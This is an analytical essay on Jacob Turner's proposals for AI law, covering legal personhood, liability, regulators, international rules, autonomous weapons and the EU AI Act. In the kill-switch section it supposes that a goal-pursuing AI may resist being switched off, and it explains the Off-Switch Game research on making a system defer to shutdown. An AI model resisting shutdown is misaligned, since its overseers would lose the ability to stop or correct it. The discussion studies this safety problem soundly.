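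Some American legislators have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho barred AI from personhood in 2022, North Dakota excluded it from the legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited its public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. Because Utah's law covers recognition as well as creation, it would obstruct the spread of AI personhood that Turner predicts. Such laws might not stop Bayern's scheme, since its legal person is an ordinary company.

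The question remains open in Britain. In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission raised legal personality for AI as a potentially radical option but did not propose it.

### Would owners escape liability?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personality in a 2017 article that Turner cites repeatedly. They feared that people would use AI persons as shields, letting a machine with little money take the blame for risks its makers had chosen to run. They also worried about machines with no human behind them, because nobody would be left to pay or to answer in court.

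They warned of the case of the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to manage the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed in 1985, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held that the states were not liable because the council was a separate legal person.

Turner replies that the same criticism applies to companies, which nobody proposes to abolish. He points out that courts have developed principles for holding the humans behind a company responsible in exceptional cases. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil.

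In English law the exception is very narrow. Under *Petrodel v Prest* (2013), which Turner also cites, a court may disregard a company's separate personality when someone deliberately uses it to evade an existing legal obligation. The logistics firm in the example owed its neighbours nothing when it registered the warehouse system, so a court would probably respect the system's separate personality, even though £1 million was far too little. Veil-piercing might catch a fraudster who moved assets into an AI person after causing an accident, but not a business that underestimated the danger, whether honestly or because it suited the business. To cover that case, lawmakers would need to set the size of the fund or require insurance before the system started work.

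### The European Parliament and the open letter

The argument became political in February 2017, when the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics. The Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options, including eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The resolution created no law, and it was more tentative than Turner later suggested when he said the Parliament had "proposed" legal personality.

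The MIT Press Reader (2020) reports that more than 250 opponents of the resolution, including scientists, wrote an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personality would fit robots. They said that a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity, while the company model assumed that humans would direct the legal person.

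Turner's idea of a bundle answers the objection about human rights, because legislators could leave those rights out. Chesterman, who himself opposes AI personality, also suspects the signatories of assuming too quickly that the status would bring every human right. Turner's requirement of human owners and directors addresses the other objection, but it makes his proposal less distinctive. An AI person controlled by human directors closely resembles an ordinary company that owns software, which existing law already allows. If the directors don't control it, that objection still stands.

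The European Parliament later changed its position. In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, it concluded that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

### Chesterman's case for waiting

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, agrees with Turner that states could make AI systems legal persons. But in 2020 he argued that this does not show they should, and that producers and users would be most likely to benefit, because they would escape some or all of their liability. In a 2026 chapter he wrote more bluntly that all legal systems "presently *should* refrain" from doing so. He writes that if a self-driving car were a legal person but owned nothing, ordering it to pay damages would have no practical effect.

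Chesterman would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against harm. He also sets out four options for more capable systems in future. States could reserve personality for humans and their institutions, or ban the creation of self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could let systems act on behalf of humans in limited fields such as trading, but never in their own name. Or they could agree on an international charter to prevent any country from granting or refusing recognition in a way that disrupts the others.

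Chesterman and Turner are closer than this suggests. Chesterman accepts that states could create corporate structures for AI systems if necessary, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and subject to the rules that bind other companies. Turner wants registration, assets and human owners. They differ mainly over whether any problem is serious enough to justify creating such structures. On present evidence Chesterman has the stronger case, because nobody has shown that legal personality would compensate victims more reliably than insurance.

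### Which copy is the person?

An AI system is harder to identify as a single legal person than a human, who has one body, or a company, which has one entry in a register. The system may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and its developer may replace the underlying model every few months. Turner illustrates the difficulty with the 2013 film *Her*, in which a seemingly single AI companion turns out to be many.

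The choice matters because it determines which assets a victim can claim. If every copy of the warehouse system were a separate legal person, the owner could divide the money into tiny funds. If all the copies in the world were one person, a single fire could use up the money that protected everyone else. If each new version were a new person, an owner could escape a debt by installing an update.

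Turner cites Curtis Karnow, who proposed in 1996 that a registry should certify AI systems by inserting a unique encrypted warranty into each one. Tom Allen and Robin Widdison suggested a register that would also record what a system was competent to do and the limits of its liability. Registration can't establish which copy of a system is "really" the person, but lawmakers can assign debts without knowing this. Companies keep their debts when all their staff change, because the law attaches the debts to the registered entity. Lawmakers could similarly attach an AI system's debts to a registration that survived every update, although they would still have to decide how many copies one registration could cover.

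### Could an AI system commit a crime?

Turner explores criminal liability through the Random Darknet Shopper, a program by the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik. From 2014 the artists gave it up to $100 in bitcoin a week to buy items at random from an illegal online market and have them posted to an exhibition. Its purchases included ecstasy pills and a fake Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the exhibits in January 2015. The authorities later returned everything except the drugs, and prosecutors brought no charges against the artists.

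Turner assumes for the sake of discussion that the program met his definition of AI, though he notes that the artists had not published its code. The assumption is generous, since a program that picks at random does not evaluate its options. The case also did not settle whether a machine can be guilty, because the prosecutors accepted that the artists had possessed the drugs for a legitimate artistic purpose.

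If an AI system were a legal person with assets, a court could fine it, as courts in many countries fine companies. The court would still have to find a guilty state of mind or apply an offence that did not require one. Chesterman doubts that prosecution would add much. Regulators can already recall a dangerous product or revoke a licence, and engineers can correct a faulty program, without a criminal conviction.

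## Who should write the rules for AI, and what should they require?

Turner wants governments to design institutions that can regulate AI before anyone writes the rules. As Michael Cross notes in his Law Gazette review, Turner points out that Isaac Asimov drafted his laws of robotics, where commentators often start, to create interesting conflicts for his stories. In a January 2019 talk transcribed by Queen's Law (2019), Turner said that the institution must have the public's trust, understand the technology well enough to write workable rules, and be able to enforce them.

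His main evidence comes from genetically modified (GM) food. He argues that campaigners in Europe took over the debate early and persuaded people, without scientific evidence, that GM food was dangerous. European farmers ended up with one licensed GM crop, a maize grown in Spain. He says American officials informed and consulted the public first, and he put the GM share of the American corn crop at 78%.

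The comparison supports early consultation more than new institutions. The United States regulated GM products mainly under existing statutes, and a 1986 federal policy divided the work among three existing agencies. European lawmakers, by contrast, wrote dedicated GM laws, but public resistance still grew.

### Who should make the rules?

Turner prefers that public bodies write the rules, because companies have a conflict of interest. In the Queen's Law talk he discussed the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, IBM and others had founded. He thought technology companies published ethical principles partly to reassure the public and head off regulation, and that many of these principles were too general to mean much. Public regulators can also come to serve the industry they oversee (regulatory capture), and they often depend on it for technical knowledge. Turner would still involve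 companies. One of his case studies is the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox, where firms test new financial products under the regulator's supervision.

Turner also wants one set of principles to govern AI in every industry, because AI is moving from systems that do one thing to systems that do many. A hospital might use a language model to summarise patients' notes while a bank uses the same model to assess loan applications. If each sector's regulator writes its own rules, the developer may face conflicting demands, and some uses may not be covered by any rules. But a missed diagnosis and an unfair loan refusal are different harms, and the people who understand them already work for the sectors' regulators. Those regulators could enforce shared principles, which would meet much of Turner's concern without requiring one body to become expert in everything.

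Turner prefers legislation to court decisions because he has doubts about test cases. A judge decides one dispute at a time, usually after somebody has suffered harm, and hears mainly from the parties. Legislators can consult more widely and act before anyone is harmed.

Turner's case for international rules is largely about trade. He gave the talk while Britain was negotiating its departure from the EU, and he used this as an example of how differing standards obstruct business. Common rules would also stop companies from moving to whichever country regulated them least. Most countries had no AI laws in 2019, so he saw a chance to agree on common ones before national differences became fixed.

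### Precedents and tools for international rules

One of Turner's precedents is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's domain name system. It worked under contract to the US government until 2016, when oversight passed to an international community of companies, governments, engineers and users. Countries accept ICANN's system because leaving it could cut them off from much of the internet, but an AI developer that ignored a safety rule would not be cut off in this way. ICANN is also a private non-profit corporation, which makes it an awkward model for someone who wants public bodies in charge.

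His other precedent is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or claiming the Moon. Turner stresses that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it during the Cold War, and that its broad principles made later cooperation possible, including the International Space Station. In the Law Gazette, Cross is less sure that the treaty offers lessons for AI. Cross argues that the two powers had their own reasons for presenting space exploration as peaceful, and that they conducted covert research in blatant breach of the treaty's principles. States also gave up little by signing, since nobody in 1967 was making money from the Moon. Companies and armies already rely on AI, so they would lose something immediately if it were restricted.

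Turner sees options between a binding global code and no common rules at all. One is a model law, which an international body drafts and each country may enact. Many countries have based their arbitration statutes on a UN model law, so businesses can expect similar procedures in each. EU law offers further options. A regulation applies directly in every member state, a directive sets a goal and lets each state decide how to reach it, and a recommendation isn't binding.

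He also proposes an International Academy for AI Law and Regulation to develop and spread expertise. Cross thinks this may be more realistic than a treaty. An academy could train officials from countries with few specialists, but it could not make a company obey them. Turner's chapter on building a regulator therefore also covers inspections and sanctions.

Simon Chesterman would give an international body a narrower job and more power. *New Institutions* (2021), his chapter on the subject, argues that countries need to act together because harmful AI systems will not stay within one jurisdiction. He imagines an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would coordinate states and enforce a few global "red lines". States might agree on a few prohibitions more easily than on a general code. But inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting nuclear plants because software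 is much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

### Rules for the people who build and use AI

Turner suggests a uniform system of professional training and regulation for AI developers, and discusses a global professional body and a version of the doctors' Hippocratic oath. Under such a system, developers might have to qualify before doing certain work and could lose their licence for serious misconduct. The main difficulty is deciding who needs a licence, because hundreds of people may contribute to an AI system, including volunteers who write free software. Licensing could also worsen a shortage of AI engineers. Turner's notes cite a 2017 report by the Chinese company Tencent, which counted 300,000 AI engineers worldwide and estimated that employers needed millions.

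A professional body might help developers refuse harmful work. Turner's notes refer to the Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after which Google decided not to renew the contract. Those employees succeeded without a professional body, but a licensed engineer could cite a duty that overrode the employer's instructions. However, professional status does not guarantee good conduct, and Turner's notes also mention the doctors of Nazi Germany.

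Auditors would inspect AI systems much as accountants inspect a company's books. Dent-Spargo praises Turner's suggestion that a specialist panel or an auditing program should review systems for bias while engineers are designing them. Keeping auditors independent would be difficult. Accountants have missed frauds at companies that were paying them, and AI auditors would also need the developer's cooperation to see how a system worked.

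Turner suggests a regulatory code for the public, similar to a driving licence, because he thinks users increasingly shape how AI systems behave. His notes mention TensorFlow, free Google software that anyone can use to build a machine-learning system. A licence might be reasonable for somebody who trains a delivery robot and sends it along a pavement, but not for somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Lawmakers would have to decide how dangerous a use must be before it requires a licence, much as they require one to drive a car but not to ride a bicycle.

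### Rules for AI systems

Turner also describes five potential laws for AI systems themselves, covering identification, explanation, bias, limits on use and a kill switch.

A law of identification would require an AI system to make clear that it is an AI. Turner's notes cite the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who proposed a "Turing Red Flag law", named after the Victorian rule that someone carrying a red flag had to walk ahead of a locomotive on the road. A poker website, for instance, might have to tell players that an opponent was a program. Honest companies could comply cheaply, but the law would do least to prevent the most harmful deception, because fraudsters who use AI to imitate a victim's relative would not comply.

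A law of explanation would require disclosing at least part of a system's reasoning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Turner complained in the Queen's Law talk that this wording came almost unchanged from a 1995 directive. The wording suits a decision tree better than a neural network. He preferred a draft Canadian directive that required officials to explain how and why they had reached a decision.

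AI decisions are difficult to explain because an accurate explanation may be useless and a simple one may be misleading. A rejected loan applicant would learn little of use from a list of the connection strengths in a neural network. Turner's notes cite a proposal by Sandra Wachter and colleagues to use counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, the bank might tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £5,000 more. The EU's Court of Justice came close to this approach in February 2025, in a case about a person who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

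American courts have disagreed about secret scoring systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, although the judge had considered a risk score whose developer kept its method secret. A federal court in Texas later let Houston teachers pursue a claim that secret performance scores threatened their jobs without due process. The school district settled before trial.

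Turner has since helped put explanation into practice by working on an "AI Explainability Statement" for Healthily, a company whose app assesses medical symptoms. A case study on the UK government's website, *Best Practice AI*, lists what the statement covers, including why the company uses AI, what data it used to design the system and how it manages bias. Fountain Court Chambers reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, approved the statement, but Simmons & Simmons' *Simmons advises on world’s first AI Explainability Statement* says only that the regulator reviewed it. Users can't learn from a general statement like this why the app gave a particular piece of advice.

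A law on bias would require developers to look for unfair treatment and correct it. Turner suggests in his notes that a system is not biased if the characteristic it uses is relevant to the task, so a program that maps a genetic disease may take account of race. But reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a program predicts reoffending in two groups of 100 defendants. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and the program labels 50 people high-risk, of whom 40 do reoffend. In group B, 20 will reoffend, and it labels 20 people high-risk, of whom 16 do. In both groups, the high-risk label is right for 80% of the people who receive it. But the program wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not have reoffended, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. If a statute simply prohibited bias, the developer would not know which of these rates to equalise.

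Laws of limitation would keep AI out of some decisions or require a human to take part. Turner's notes mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Human involvement helps only if the person has the time and authority to disagree. A loan officer with two minutes for each file will probably accept whatever the computer recommends. Turner's notes also cite guidance from European data protection authorities, who warned companies that token human involvement would not exempt a decision from the GDPR's rules.

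A kill switch would let people interrupt a system safely, either temporarily or permanently. This poses an engineering problem, because cutting the power to a car on a motorway could cause a crash. A system that pursues a goal may also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off before it succeeds.

Turner's notes cite "The Off-Switch Game", in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the system uncertain about what its owner wants. Suppose a robot believes there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the decision to an owner who knows whether the plan is good, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does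 best by letting the owner switch it off. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain its plan is good, and shrinks if the owner makes mistakes.

Dent-Spargo, who likens the book to a set of blueprints, thinks it could have included a few concrete recommendations but calls this a minor complaint. Turner would reply that the new institutions should settle the details. That answer is reasonable for a kill switch, whose design depends on the machine, but less satisfactory for bias, because most of the problem is choosing a measure of fairness.

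### Should states ban autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. In August 2017, 116 experts, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, called for a ban on them. In his Spectator article *We should regulate, not ban killer robots*, Turner replied that their call would be futile because China, Russia and the United States were already developing such weapons and would not want to give up an advantage. He also argued that it was becoming harder to ban a single application of AI, because the same program could serve many purposes. IBM's Watson won a television quiz in 2011, and essentially the same program was later used in medicine, law and cooking.

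Campaigners want a ban because they think autonomous weapons endanger civilians and could start an arms race. Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* compares the proposed ban to those on chemical and biological weapons. In The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, an organiser of an earlier open letter reports that more than 2,700 researchers had signed it. They wanted to ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The 116 experts also stressed urgency, though Ball (2017) argued in *We can’t ban killer robots* that such systems already existed, citing the SGR-A1 sentry gun.

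Turner is right that a ban would be hard to enforce, since a software update might be enough to remove the human from a weapon's controls. His argument about multi-purpose technology is weaker. Lasers have many civilian uses, yet in 1995 states agreed a protocol, which Turner's notes cite, that prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people without banning the technology itself. Turner's pessimism also fits poorly with his enthusiasm for the Outer Space Treaty, in which rival powers gave up a possible military advantage.

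Those who want to ban autonomous weapons and those who want to regulate them may disagree less than they appear to. Banning weapons that lack meaningful human control would have much the same effect as requiring such control. The two sides would still disagree about a weapon that could operate without a human but obeyed strict limits on where and when it attacked.

### From principles to binding law

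About two years after the book appeared, Turner wrote in *Are there any decisions which AI should never take?* that companies' vague principles were giving way to detailed checklists. He saw a trend towards matching precautions to risk, and expected binding laws in the United States, the EU and China. The article focuses on advising companies how to prepare for regulation, and neither repeats nor retracts the book's call for new institutions.

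By 2024 there was much more AI law for Turner to describe. Fountain Court's *The Law of Artificial Intelligence 2nd edition published* (2024) describes his chapter with Leah Gardner on international regulation, which covers the EU, five other countries and the principles of bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. According to Fountain Court Chambers, he also discussed the philosophy behind different regulatory approaches on The Legal 500 Podcast that year. He spoke about AI and the UK's government and judiciary the same year, at an event that the law firm Rosenblatt (2024) recorded. He has since joined two panels of barristers who act for the UK government, one from September 2025 and the other from January 2026.

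The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the closest large-scale counterpart to Turner's design. It applies across industries but excludes military uses, and it places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications.

| Turner's proposal | Nearest equivalent in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Identification | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
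| Explanation | People can ask for the main reasons behind certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems |
| Bias | Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias |
| Limits on use | The Act bans some practices, including social scoring |
| Kill switch | Human overseers of high-risk systems must be able to stop them safely |
| Licences for developers and users | None |

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duty to disclose AI since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to apply at the same time as the disclosure duty, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

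This overlap is not evidence that Turner influenced the Act. In the Queen's Law talk, he compared several codes proposed by other bodies and found that they already agreed on much of the substance, and that every one included explanation or transparency. The EU also didn't follow his order of work, because it set up its AI Office only when the Act was nearly finished.

Britain has relied on its existing regulators to oversee AI. *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel*, from the legal research company Chambers and Partners (2025), describes a patchwork in which bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the medicines regulator apply existing law, guided by five general principles that include safety and fairness. The principles apply across industries, but no single AI regulator enforces them. The government planned a bill for March 2025 but delayed it.

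On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter (December 2026) reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham wants international principles before a domestic bill. Turner would presumably welcome the attempt at an international agreement, but he has criticised governments for writing principles before building institutions to apply them.

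Several international bodies now work on AI. In 2019, Turner drew attention to a new committee of the International Organization for Standardization, which held its first meeting in China. The committee has since produced a voluntary standard for how organisations manage AI. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, along with a regular dialogue between governments. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but the treaty leaves enforcement to the countries that join. None of these bodies can inspect or fine an AI company.
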